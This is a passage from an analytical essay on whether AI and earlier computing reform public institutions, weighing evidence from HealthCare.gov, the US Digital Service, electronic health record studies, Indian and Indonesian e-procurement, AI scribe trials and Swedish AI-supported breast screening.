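AI could differ from earlier computing in who decides to use it. A city in 1976 needed senior officials to approve a mainframe, whereas a caseworker today may find AI already built into the office software. The theory depends on managers choosing the tools, so it is less certain to hold when staff can start using them on their own. Managers can still restrict the tools later, or decide which of their results count.

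The spread of personal computers raised a similar hope. The 6,000 largest US city governments had 20,000 of them in 1987 and 440,000 in 1993. In 1995, Kraemer and colleagues thought networked computers and email might help new people gain influence. By 2003, Kraemer and King were more confident than before that information technology does not cause administrative reform.

The research covers competition from outside in much less depth. Kraemer and Dutton didn't study how computing affected a city's relations with other organisations. Kraemer and King find that outsiders can have large effects in business. Dell, a relative newcomer to the personal computer industry, organised its production around customer demand, and established companies copied it as they lost sales.

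Kraemer and King doubt that governments can change like this, because people who depend on public services would suffer if the organisations providing them collapsed. But Uber put pressure on New York's taxi rules without replacing the city government. The reinforcement finding is therefore a good reason to doubt that a tool managers choose will reform their institution, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a rival they didn't choose.

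### HealthCare.gov: crisis, technology or political backing?

The US government built HealthCare.gov so that people could buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health reform. The website opened on 1 October 2013, and only six people managed to sign up on the first day (Moynihan 2024, *The New Progressives?*). The government repaired the site within two months, and in 2014 it set up the US Digital Service, a White House unit of technologists who helped agencies improve their services. The episode seems at first to show computing forcing a government to change.

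The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the health department's internal watchdog, interviewed 86 people for a case study of what had gone wrong with HealthCare.gov. It found that the most serious problem was a lack of clear leadership. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency responsible for the site, also spent too long on policy, managed its main software contract badly and resisted bad news.

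For the first three weeks after the launch, teams in different places each watched part of the system, and nobody had both an overview of it and the authority to act. On 22 October the department announced new leadership. The US chief technology officer recruited engineers from leading technology companies, and a new project lead reported to White House staff. Government employees and contractors began working as one team, with tasks assigned by skill. At first the team had so little monitoring equipment that it often learned from CNN that the site was down.

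The team chose to repair the existing code rather than start again. The site worked 42% of the time in early November and more than 90% of the time by the end of the month. By the end of the first enrolment period, 5.4 million people had chosen an insurance plan through the site.

Better technology explains part of the recovery. New monitoring tools helped, and progress sped up once a contractor had added enough computing capacity in mid-November, but much of the software was the same code that had failed in October. The crisis doesn't fully explain the recovery either, because the first three weeks were also a crisis. Clear authority with White House backing was probably essential, but it arrived along with skilled engineers and a public deadline, and we can't tell from one case how much each contributed.

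The same question arises about the US Digital Service. Before the HealthCare.gov crisis, Pahlka was working in the White House and trying to set up such a unit, modelled on Britain's Government Digital Service. In the ChinaTalk interview *State Capacity for the AI Era*, she says the work was going very slowly and probably wouldn't have succeeded without the crisis. The Shorenstein Center's *The Story of the United States Digital Service*, an oral history based on more than 40 interviews, puts more weight on the years of groundwork from which the unit grew.

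These accounts are compatible, because the groundwork produced people with a plan and the crisis got them the president's attention. Schulte (2018) reports that Obama saw the rescue as "a recipe for something larger". In an interview with Moynihan in *Revisiting the Origins of Civic Tech*, two founding members, Emily Tavoulareas and Kathy Pham, list support from the top among the reasons the service succeeded. Tavoulareas says the main lesson was that "technology is neither the problem nor the solution".

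HealthCare.gov gives little support to the causal claim about edge uses, because it was a large central project required by law, and the pressure for change came from its failure rather than its success. It is also only one case, and a fair test of whether failures lead to reform would include other large failures, such as the National Programme for IT in the English NHS.

The service didn't change many general rules, either. It had about 150 people after nearly two years, according to its page at USENIX, an association for computing professionals. Moynihan notes that it could advise agencies but couldn't impose a government-wide approach on most issues. It hired technologists through special arrangements that allowed terms of up to four years, which was closer to an exemption than to central reform. The ordinary civil service rules, which public employee unions had fought to keep, stayed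 in place.

Pahlka expects AI to run into the same limit. New Jersey's unemployment insurance system operates under 7,119 pages of active regulations, and AI could make it much easier to work out which regulations to remove. But Pahlka told ChinaTalk that although AI can rewrite a law, it can't get the new version passed.

### What became of the US Digital Service

The service lasted about a decade in its original form. On 20 January 2025, President Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service, after the new Department of Government Efficiency, and moved it out of the White House budget office, according to *DOGE* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Its work now included advancing plans to cut staff, regulations and spending. Fortune (2025) reported that 21 employees resigned on 25 February, saying they would not "carry out or legitimize DOGE's actions".

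The order also created a temporary organisation inside the service, and that organisation ended on 4 July 2026. The service itself has no end date, but it is unclear whether it is still active. Moynihan (2026), in *DOGE vs. Civic Tech*, says the original US Digital Service was eliminated and its permanent successor seems inactive. An official had said in April that the successor was adding staff, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog finds scant records of DOGE ethics training, financial disclosures*.

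Reinforcement explains this outcome fairly well. Obama used the service to improve public services, and its work changed when control passed to a president with different aims. Because its powers came from the White House rather than from a law, Trump could reorganise it with an executive order. The order also made it a free-standing part of the president's office. Tavoulareas told Moynihan that some of its own staff had wanted that promotion during Obama's second term.

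## What statistical studies of electronic health records and electronic purchasing found

Comparing thousands of cases can sometimes separate causes that a single case like HealthCare.gov can't. Economists have tried this with electronic health records, which replace a hospital's paper charts, and electronic procurement, which lets a government advertise contracts and deal with bidders online. Both have spread widely and unevenly enough to make such comparisons possible.

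### The HITECH Act

In February 2009 the US Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act, or HITECH, as part of its economic stimulus package. The Act paid hospitals and doctors to adopt certified electronic records if they met "meaningful use" standards. *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* reports that these standards became more demanding over three stages, and that clinicians who didn't take part faced cuts in federal health payments from 2015. Hospitals received about $21 billion, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017).

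HITECH is a useful test because Congress first changed the payment rules for the whole country, and researchers could then see whether adoption sped up. But the reform was narrow, since it paid for one kind of tool and left hospitals' hiring, lines of authority and main sources of income largely unchanged.

Many hospitals had adopted the simpler parts of electronic health records before any federal payments arrived, but far fewer had adopted the parts that change how doctors work. In 2009, between 75% and 85% of hospitals already had older components such as a central database of patient information, according to *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Forman and colleagues, 2012). Fewer than 25% had newer ones, such as systems in which doctors enter their own orders for drugs and tests.

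### How much adoption the payments caused

Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha (2017) measured the Act's effect by comparing 4,268 hospitals eligible for the payments with 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015. Only short-term acute care hospitals were eligible.

In the years before the payments (2008 to 2010), the share of eligible hospitals with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year. In the years after they began (2011 to 2015), it grew by 14.2 points a year. A before-and-after comparison would credit the Act with the whole increase of 11 points, but growth also sped up in the ineligible hospitals, from 0.1 to 3.3 points a year. Difference-in-differences subtracts that second change from the first:

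effect = (14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 7.8 points a year

The paper gives 7.9, presumably because it uses unrounded figures. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as cheaper computers. It also removes fixed differences between the groups, such as the eligible hospitals' initial lead.

The method assumes that, without the Act, annual growth would have risen by the same amount in both groups. That is doubtful because new technologies tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Eligible hospitals were already adopting records before 2011, when the others had barely started. Adoption might therefore have sped up more at the eligible hospitals even without the money, in which case 7.8 is too high.

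Other problems push the estimate down. The "before" years include most of two years in which hospitals knew the payments were coming, and some may have bought early. Ineligible hospitals may also have benefited from better products that suppliers developed for subsidised customers. The evidence that the payments sped up adoption is fairly strong, but the exact figure is less reliable.

Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* reports that the effect was especially large in for-profit hospitals. This strengthens the case that the payments were the cause, because for-profit hospitals are the most likely to respond to money.

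Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2014) estimated a smaller effect in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*. They found that 77% of independent hospitals had electronic records in 2011, and calculated that 67% would have had them without the Act. That ten-point effect is much smaller than 7.8 points a year for five years, or 39 points in total. But the payments had only just begun in 2011, so the two estimates may not conflict much. They do suggest different long-run effects. If 67% of hospitals would have adopted records anyway, the Act mostly brought forward purchases they were already going to make.

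The measured share of hospitals using electronic health records depends on the definition. According to Healthcare Dive, 96% of hospitals had a certified system in 2015, but only 84% had at least a "basic" one, which must perform a particular list of functions. *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* reports that hospital use rose by 87 percentage points after 2008, but its measure switches in 2014 from systems with certain functions to certified systems, which probably accounts for some of the rise.

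### Why doctors' offices responded less

HITECH also paid doctors in their own practices, with much weaker results. Stephen Mennemeyer and co-authors used adoption of electronic records before the Act to predict what adoption would have been without it. Healthcare Dive reports that adoption of any kind of electronic record may have been 7% above the prediction, but the estimate was not statistically significant and shrank or turned negative when the researchers changed their model. They found no substantial effect on adoption of basic systems.

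A forecast is a weaker comparison than a group of doctors who weren't offered the payments, so the study doesn't prove that the payments failed. Adler-Milstein and Jha suggest that hospitals might have responded more because suppliers had better products for them than for small practices, and because hospitals were better equipped to deal with a complicated incentive scheme. Central government payments may therefore do little for organisations that lack the staff to deal with the rules.

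Mennemeyer told Medical Xpress (2015) that the models suggested adoption came from "imitation", as doctors "mimic their peers' technology use or respond to mandates". This explanation covers both doctors who copy a neighbour's edge use and doctors who obey a central rule. Only the copying would support the view that successful edge uses spread by example.

### Whether the records improved care

In 2005 researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, predicted that widespread electronic records could save as much as $81 billion a year and improve patients' health. Adoption alone would not show that these benefits had occurred.

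Agha (2011), in *Essays on Health Economics and Technology Adoption*, tested that kind of prediction on 2.5 million admissions to about 3,880 hospitals between 1998 and 2005. The patients had Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and were admitted with serious conditions such as heart attacks, strokes and hip fractures. Agha compared each hospital before and after it bought electronic records or decision support (software that gives doctors reminders and warnings), allowing for trends in the same state and at hospitals of similar size.

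The hospitals in Agha's study bought their systems before HITECH existed, so the study tests the timing claim fairly directly. Medical spending rose by about 1.3% after adoption. The share of patients who died within a year barely changed, falling by 0.03 percentage points from about 10%, with a margin of error from roughly four fewer deaths per thousand patients to three more. Agha found no improvement in readmissions or complications either.

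Reports of harm from drugs rose slightly, even though a benefit should have been easiest to find here, since about two-thirds of hospitals in a related survey had software that warned doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. The increase was only marginally significant, and better record-keeping might have uncovered cases that hospitals used to miss.

Agha's study can't rule out four fewer deaths per thousand, which would matter a great deal. It also covers only older patients and the software of the time, and it dates adoption from when the hospital signed the contract, though staff might not use the system for another year or two. But the results offer little support for a J-curve explanation. Agha followed hospitals for up to five years after adoption, and deaths, complications and readmissions did not fall noticeably in the later years.

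The way hospitals and doctors are paid may partly explain why the savings never appeared. Supporters had expected electronic records to cut repeated tests, since a doctor could look up the earlier result. Agha found that patients had slightly more electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) after adoption, including more repeats. Doctors told Agha that a second test is more useful when they can easily compare it with the first. They also had little financial reason to order fewer. If payment is the explanation, hospitals couldn't have fixed the problem alone, because Medicare sets its own payment rules.

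*The Impact of Health Information Technology on Hospital Productivity* (Lee, McCullough and Town, 2012) used the accounts of 309 California hospitals from 1997 to 2007. It measured output as value added, which is a hospital's revenue minus what it spends on supplies and other purchased inputs. An extra dollar of computer equipment and software brought the median hospital a net gain of about $1.04. Information technology explained about 6% of the growth in value added over the period, even though hospitals more than tripled their investment in it. Nearly all the growth came from using more staff and equipment, with little change in how productively hospitals used them.

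Value added is an awkward measure of public benefit. If better software helps a hospital charge for treatments it used to leave unbilled, its revenue rises and it looks more productive, but insurers and taxpayers pay the difference. The measure also misses any improvement in care that doesn't bring in more patients or higher prices. The sample leaves out the hospitals of Kaiser Permanente, which combines insurance, doctors and hospitals in one organisation. Kaiser keeps the money it saves by avoiding unnecessary tests, so one might expect electronic records to do best in its hospitals.

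Later research is somewhat more favourable. Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018), in *Electronic Health Records Associated with Lower Hospital Mortality after Systems Have Time to Mature*, studied the years around HITECH. They found that hospitals with more electronic functions had higher death rates at first but improved as the systems aged, a J-curve that Agha did not find. Bronsoler, Doyle and Van Reenen (2021), in *The Impact of Healthcare IT on Clinical Quality, Productivity and Workers*, reviewed the literature and concluded that health technology improves clinical outcomes, though only modestly so far. The results are still mixed enough to warrant suspicion of any single number.

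### Which hospitals gained

An average effect near zero can hide large gains at some hospitals and losses at others. Dranove, Forman and colleagues looked for such differences in the operating costs of thousands of US hospitals between 1996 and 2009. They expected electronic records to save money where hospitals could easily find people with computing skills, so they compared hospitals in areas where local industry used a lot of information technology with hospitals in areas where it didn't.

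Hospitals' costs generally rose at first after they adopted electronic records. In the technology-heavy areas, costs were 3.4% lower from three years after a hospital adopted a basic system. Elsewhere, adoption raised costs by up to 4%, and they stayed above their old level. Advanced systems initially raised costs much less at hospitals that already employed programmers and used a lot of software, but the other hospitals soon caught up, perhaps by hiring experienced staff.

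This is some of the better evidence for the timing claim. The hospitals that saved money needed complementary changes, but they could make them by hiring locally. Rural hospitals faced the same national rules and got worse results, so central rules can't be the whole explanation. The finding depends on the assumption that adopters' costs in the two kinds of area would otherwise have followed similar paths. It is also in some tension with the work of Lee and colleagues, who found no sign that information technology made hospital staff more productive, although they studied only California and didn't look at local industry.

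Management may matter as much as technical skill. *Leveraging EHRs to Improve Hospital Performance* (Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2014) compared management scores and electronic records with the treatment of heart attack patients in 191 hospitals. Trained interviewers had asked managers how their hospital standardised procedures, monitored performance, set targets and handled staff, and each hospital got a score from 1 to 5.

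On average, electronic records made no difference to deaths, length of stay or payments, but the results for length of stay varied with how well the hospital was managed. At a badly managed hospital, with a management score of 2, the predicted stay was 6.9 days with electronic records and 5.0 without. At a well-managed hospital, with a score of 4, it was 3.7 days with records and 4.7 without. Payments followed a similar pattern, but the study found no clear effect on deaths.

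Those figures are weak evidence. Only 12% of the hospitals, about 23, had electronic records, and most hospitals scored close to 3, so the predictions for scores of 2 and 4 must rest on very few hospitals. The researchers also warn that good managers may simply employ more skilled staff. Still, the result fits other evidence that the same software can help one organisation and hurt another.

Most of what the interviewers asked about is within a hospital's control. A hospital can set clear targets without federal legislation, for example, but it may need an incentive to do so. Adler-Milstein and colleagues complain that the meaningful-use standards mainly rewarded hospitals for having particular functions rather than for changing how they managed care. They thought hospital leaders would take more notice if their income depended on results.

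### Organisation, payment and paperwork

There is little sign that hospitals reorganised when they adopted electronic records. In Agha's data, patients saw about as many doctors as before and stayed about as long. Nursing staff didn't shrink, although the software took over some of the nurses' record-keeping. These measures suggest that hospitals absorbed the software into their existing ways of working, but they are crude and would miss a change in who makes decisions on a ward.

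The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a programme in which doctors and hospitals can share the savings if they keep Medicare's costs down. Dranove, Forman and colleagues note that taking part depended on using electronic records. Only about 30% of hospitals had any advanced elements of these records in 2009, so their adoption probably didn't lead to the new payment system. Congress was trying to encourage adoption. Records may still have made the new payments workable, as computers did for central accounting in cities.

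The evidence is reassuring about another common fear, that hospitals would use the software to make patients look sicker on paper and charge more for them. Agha found no significant change in the billing weights that Medicare attaches to each diagnosis. Lee and Choi (2021), in *Improved efficiency of coding systems with health information technology*, studied 309 California hospitals from 2009 to 2015 and found that more technology could lower the average severity that hospitals recorded, which they attributed to more accurate coding.

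The complaint that electronic records mainly created more typing is harder to assess, because insurance claims don't show how long doctors spend typing. In a 2015 survey sponsored by Kareo, a company that sells software to medical practices, 37% of respondents said they saw fewer patients after adopting electronic records, and 68% said the records hadn't yet paid for themselves. The survey recorded impressions, so it can't show how much of this the software caused. But doctors were frustrated enough to create a market for AI tools that write their notes.

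### Electronic procurement in India and Indonesia

Procurement offers a cleaner test of whether a tool can help while the rules stay the same. In *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?*, Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues (2016) studied a rural road programme in India and public works in Indonesia. In both countries, the rules for choosing the winning bidder were the same on paper and online.

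The old system left plenty of room for cheating. Contractors in India said that officials lost or altered bids and that rivals physically stopped them from bidding. Of the 188 road contracts the researchers examined in the state of Uttar Pradesh from before the change, 155 drew only one bid. In 24 of the other 33, officials disqualified every bidder except one on technical grounds, which left no competition on price.

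The Indian system put invitations to bid in a searchable database and let contractors upload their documents. It also hid firms' names and prices from officials until they had finished the technical checks. Indonesia's system was less complete because a regulation still required firms to submit final bids on paper. But firms could download the bidding documents, so officials could no longer claim to have run out of copies.

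Nine of the 27 Indian states and territories in the study had adopted the system by August 2009, at different times, and Indonesia extended its own system outwards from Jakarta over about five years. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare places that had switched with places that hadn't yet. Some Indonesian contracts stayed on paper even after a province adopted the system. Comparing online contracts with paper ones would have been misleading, because an official with something to hide might have kept a contract on paper, so the researchers based their estimates on when each province got the system.

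They found no clear fall in prices. In India they could rule out a drop of more than 2.7% in the value of contracts. The Indonesian estimates suggested savings of 2% to 5%, but savings this small could have been due to chance, and the margin of error for construction was wide.

Quality did improve in both India and Indonesia, but in different ways. In India, independent inspectors graded roads about 12% higher under electronic procurement. The inspectors were retired engineers from other states who visited randomly chosen roads, so local officials had less chance to arrange a good report. Indian roads were still finished as late as before. In Indonesia, where the researchers had no inspection data, the share of construction projects finished on time rose from 5% to 20%.

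Online bidding seems to have improved quality without lowering prices because it attracted better builders who charged about the same. Winning firms came more often from outside the region and tended to have better records on other contracts. If online bidding had attracted more firms of the same standard instead, competition might have pushed prices down. A finance ministry that looked only at prices would have concluded that the system had failed.

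The main weakness is that governments didn't choose at random where to start. Andhra Pradesh, the first Indian state to switch, was already a leader in technology, and Indonesia began with its more developed regions. Difference-in-differences accounts for such places being better run all along, but not for the possibility that they were improving faster. The researchers checked that adoption hadn't coincided with a change in budgets or in the number of projects. Finding improvements in two different countries also makes a coincidence less likely.

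The study is strong evidence that a public institution can benefit from software without changing its rules for awarding contracts. It is weaker evidence that benefits start at the edge of an institution, because governments chose the systems and told their offices to use them. India had already passed a law in 2000 to give electronic transactions legal force, and several states then passed their own laws on electronic procurement.

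### Applying this to AI

Electronic procurement helped largely by taking choices away from officials, who could no longer hide a document or look at a rival's price. By contrast, an AI tool that scores bids or drafts tenders makes judgements or helps an official make them, and the evidence from Indian roads doesn't show whether those judgements would be any good. If an official can still choose which bidders to disqualify, a faster tender might go to the same contractor as before.

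Decision support is the closest thing to AI in the hospital studies. Most of it followed fixed rules, such as warning doctors who prescribed a drug to which the patient was allergic. A model that reads scans has different strengths and makes different mistakes, so Agha's results are a poor guide to its accuracy, but a better one to how doctors would use its findings if their income and queue of patients stayed the same.

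AI will also be harder to study in this way. Agha could treat a hospital's system as roughly unchanged for five years, whereas a supplier may replace the model inside an AI product several times in that period. There may also be no hospitals left without AI to serve as a comparison group. More than 95% of US hospitals had certified record systems by 2017, according to *The Impact of Health Information Sharing on Hospital Costs*, and a supplier that adds AI to its record system can reach all its customers in one update.

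These studies measure adoption, costs and quality, but none tests whether using a tool led anyone to change the general rules. Difference-in-differences could in principle test that if some places used the tool and others didn't, and each could change its own rules. But national rules usually change for everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group. Even India's staggered rollout wouldn't have helped, because every state in the road programme used the same national bidding document.

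## What trials of AI in clinics and government offices measured

Randomised trials avoid some of the problems of the hospital and procurement studies because they assign the tool at random. If a health system gives a random half of its doctors an AI tool, both halves work under the same payment rules and managers, so a later difference between them is probably due to the tool.

A trial like this can't test whether AI causes reform, because new general rules usually apply to both groups. To test that, researchers would have to give the tool to some whole institutions and not others, then wait years to see which ones changed their rules.

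### How an AI scribe writes a note

Several research groups have tested AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the doctor's note, on doctors who kept their usual schedules and pay. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) describes how doctors use a scribe made by the company Abridge. The doctor picks the appointment from the day's schedule, asks for the patient's consent and starts recording. The software transcribes the conversation and drafts a note in the standard medical format. The doctor can highlight part of the draft to see the matching transcript or hear the recording, then corrects the text and sends it to the patient's record.

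This is clearly an edge use, because the doctor remains responsible for the note and the insurer's rules for its contents stay the same. The main change is that the doctor edits a draft instead of writing one.

### What the randomised trials found

Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors from 14 specialties to one of three groups for two months from November 2024. One group could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another could use a rival product, Nabla, and a control group wrote notes as usual. The researchers used computer logs to measure how long doctors spent writing notes.

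Doctors using Nabla cut their writing time by 9.5% relative to the control group (confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Doctors using DAX cut theirs by 1.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. HealthDay reports that Nabla users saved an estimated 41 seconds, while doctors in the control group saved 18 seconds without any scribe. A before-and-after study with no control group would have attributed all 41 seconds to Nabla.

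The doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, but the trial averaged the effect over all visits. If Nabla's 9.5% average saving came entirely from the 29.5% of visits in which doctors used it, the saving in those visits was about 32% (9.5 divided by 0.295). Doctors probably chose the visits that suited it best, so they might not save 32% by using it in every visit.

The scribes also seem to have made the work feel easier. On a task-load scale from 0 to 400, scores fell by 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla, relative to the control group. Work exhaustion, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.32 with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla. Both Nabla results narrowly missed statistical significance.

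The product that saved no measurable time did at least as well on these scales as the one that saved time. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than remembering a conversation and writing it up, even if it takes as long. But the doctors knew which group they were in, and people who have just received a new tool may answer a survey more positively. The doctors also reported that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant mistakes, so someone still had to read them carefully.

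A second randomised trial found a larger time saving. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually gets the tool but chance decides which groups get it first. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that clinicians using the scribes spent 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) less per day on documentation and were less exhausted.

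These results support the claim that AI benefits slow-moving institutions before they are reformed, though the gains are modest. Doctors benefited within weeks, without hospitals having to change how they hire, budget or get paid.

### What doctors reported and what the computers recorded

The most striking figures on AI scribes come from weaker studies. Olson and colleagues surveyed clinicians in six US health systems before and after 30 days with Abridge, and the share with symptoms of burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. The study included 263 clinicians, but one health system hadn't asked about burnout, so that result is based on 186 people, about 24 fewer of whom had symptoms after the 30 days.

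The researchers who analysed the survey answers took no money from Abridge and had registered their plan in advance, but the study had no control group and all the clinicians had volunteered. Of the 451 who joined, only 272 completed both surveys, and those who disliked the scribe may have been more likely to drop out. The surveys weren't anonymous, and Abridge itself sent them out in five of the six systems.

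Clinicians in a smaller pilot in Hawaii reported larger time savings than the computer logs showed. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) followed 79 clinicians for three months. Before the pilot, 25 of them said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours. Afterwards only six said so, and most clinicians reported saving hours every week. The logs showed that frequent users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day writing notes. Their recorded work outside office hours fell by less than four minutes a day, a change that could easily have been due to chance.

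The survey covered everyone, while the logs covered only frequent users, so the two aren't fully comparable. But frequent users should have saved more time than the rest, which makes the gap harder to explain. Clinicians also felt much better able to give patients their undivided attention, but patients reported little difference. Among frequent users' patients, 92.6% said before the pilot that the clinician definitely listened carefully, and 93.2% said so during it. Burnout fell from 59.5% to 50.6%, but the change was not statistically significant.

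Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) reviewed 21 studies in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* and combined results where they could. They estimated that AI scribes reduced documentation time by 0.24 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a reduction of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61. That range includes zero and is too wide to show whether scribes save time.

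It is better evidence that there wasn't much to combine. The estimate rests on two studies, and the margin of error depends heavily on that number:

margin of error = multiplier × standard error

The method Gong and colleagues chose uses a multiplier of 12.7 for two studies, compared with about 1.96 for a large number of studies. A multiplier of 1.96 would have given a range from a reduction of about 0.38 to one of about 0.11, which excludes zero. Their caution is reasonable, because two studies provide very little evidence of how results vary from place to place. They also left out any study that measured time but not workload or burnout, so the calculation omits much of the evidence on time.

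Across three pooled studies, AI scribes roughly halved the odds of burnout. But the expected range for a new hospital runs from a 94% fall in the odds to almost a fourfold rise, and the reviewers rate the evidence as low in certainty.

### Where the saved time goes

A doctor who saves 15 minutes could see another patient, go home earlier, talk to patients for longer or answer messages, and only some of these would shorten a waiting list. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) is the largest study of what clinicians do with the time they save. It used difference-in-differences to compare 1,809 clinicians who got an AI scribe with 6,772 who didn't, at five US academic health systems.

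For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, clinicians with a scribe spent 16 minutes less on documentation. Their total time in the electronic record fell by 13.4 minutes, so they probably spent a little of the time saved on other work in the record, such as answering patients' messages. Their work outside scheduled hours fell by about three minutes, which was not statistically significant. Clinicians with a scribe also saw 0.49 more patients a week than they otherwise would have.

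Suppose a clinician has 24 scheduled hours a week and each visit takes 20 minutes. The scribe saves 48 minutes of documentation. Half an extra visit takes up ten of those minutes, and other work in the record takes up perhaps another eight. Most of the remaining half hour is unaccounted for, because the researchers didn't measure how clinicians spent their time away from the computer.

The "more patients" result is relative to clinicians without scribes. In the raw averages, weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 among clinicians who got scribes and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the others. The scribes may have slowed a decline, which is useful, but patients at these clinics wouldn't have seen more appointments available.

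Clinicians mostly chose whether to have a scribe, and those who wanted one may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Still, the two groups had mostly followed similar trends beforehand. Clinicians who used the scribe more also tended to save more time. Those who used it for at least half their visits spent 27 minutes less on documentation and saw one more patient a week, but only about a third of clinicians with a scribe used it that often.

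Other studies also found that the time saved rarely shortened the working day. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department. Doctors who used a scribe spent 73 seconds less per patient on notes during the shift, but nine seconds more after it. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, clinicians spent a median of 2.4 minutes less in the record per appointment, but their after-hours work did not clearly fall. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observers timed family doctors and found that they spent 43 seconds less on documentation per consultation, but the consultations took as long as before.

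One explanation is that clinics schedule appointments in fixed blocks. A doctor who finishes a 20-minute appointment in 19 minutes can't see another patient in the spare minute, and the next patient may not have arrived. None of the five health systems required clinicians to book more patients as a condition of getting a scribe. A clinic could shorten its appointments or add one at the end of the day, and in many places a local manager could make that decision. Either would be a complementary change, like factory owners rearranging their machines. Researchers could test the effect by giving some clinics a scribe alone and others a scribe with a new schedule.

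Burnout improved, but the time savings were small, and Rebecca Mishuris, who worked on the five-system study, said in a Mass General Brigham announcement that they were "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout". Perhaps doctors value being able to look at the patient instead of the keyboard. If so, they can benefit from a scribe even where their employer sees no gain in what it normally measures.

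### Higher bills

Some of the benefit goes to the hospital as revenue. Rotenstein and colleagues estimated that each clinician with a scribe brought in another $167 a month. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) estimated a gain of $3,044 a year per doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, one of the same five health systems. Doctors with scribes saw 0.80 more patients a week and billed slightly more for each visit.

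The larger bills could be legitimate. US insurers pay more for complicated visits, and the doctor has to document the complications. A scribe that writes down everything the patient mentions may justify a higher bill for work that doctors previously did but didn't charge for. It could also help a hospital charge for complexity that made no difference to the patient's care, which critics call upcoding. Holmgren and colleagues found no rise in rejected claims, but they say they couldn't distinguish more accurate billing from upcoding.

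Hospitals and insurers disagree about which it is. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* describes how the data company Trilliant Health analysed six large hospitals and health systems that had announced they were using scribes. At all six, bills shifted towards more expensive kinds of visit between 2018 and 2024. Those years included a pandemic, so the shift alone can't show that scribes caused it. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) reports that a company working with the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers estimated that AI in hospital billing added $2.3 billion to spending over three years. That figure covers far more than scribes, and insurers have an interest in a high number.

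The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that insurers, not hospitals, inflate diagnoses. It cites a government advisory commission's finding that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans. That may be true, but hospitals could be doing it too. Consultant360 reports that diagnostic codes became more accurate in the randomised trial, which gives some support to the hospitals' position.

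Agha's study of Medicare patients found little sign of this problem with earlier electronic records. Scribes may be different because they write far more of the note. According to Axios, hospitals and insurers in one working group agreed that billing had become more intensive, particularly as scribes spread in the previous year, and some insurers have responded by cutting payments or checking bills more strictly.

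This is a small piece of evidence for the causal claim, because an edge use may have led the organisations that control payment to change their terms. If so, they did it to protect their budgets rather than to modernise health care. As with earlier hospital software, the extra revenue is not in itself a public benefit, because someone else pays it.

### Breast screening in Sweden

AI scribes mostly help the person who writes the note. The best trial of whether AI helps patients is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening study whose final results appeared in January 2026. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for regular mammograms (X-rays of the breast), and two radiologists normally read each one. A European Commission guideline also suggests double reading for organised screening programmes. Breast radiologists are scarce, so the second reading is a good place to save time.

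*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups in 2021 and 2022. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. For the other half, AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

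Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the other group, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Detection was 29% higher with AI, and the reading workload was 44% lower. The number of women called back for a false alarm did not rise significantly.

Screening can find more cancers without improving, because some would never have harmed the woman. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, or within two years of the last. These tend to be more aggressive. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.

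The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI was no worse than two readers, allowing a margin of 20%. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a range of uncertainty from 0.65 to 1.18. Because 1.18 is below 1.20, AI passed the test. But the range also includes 1, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the number counted in the trial but is a stronger claim than the results support.

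The trial did find a significant improvement in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening/(cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

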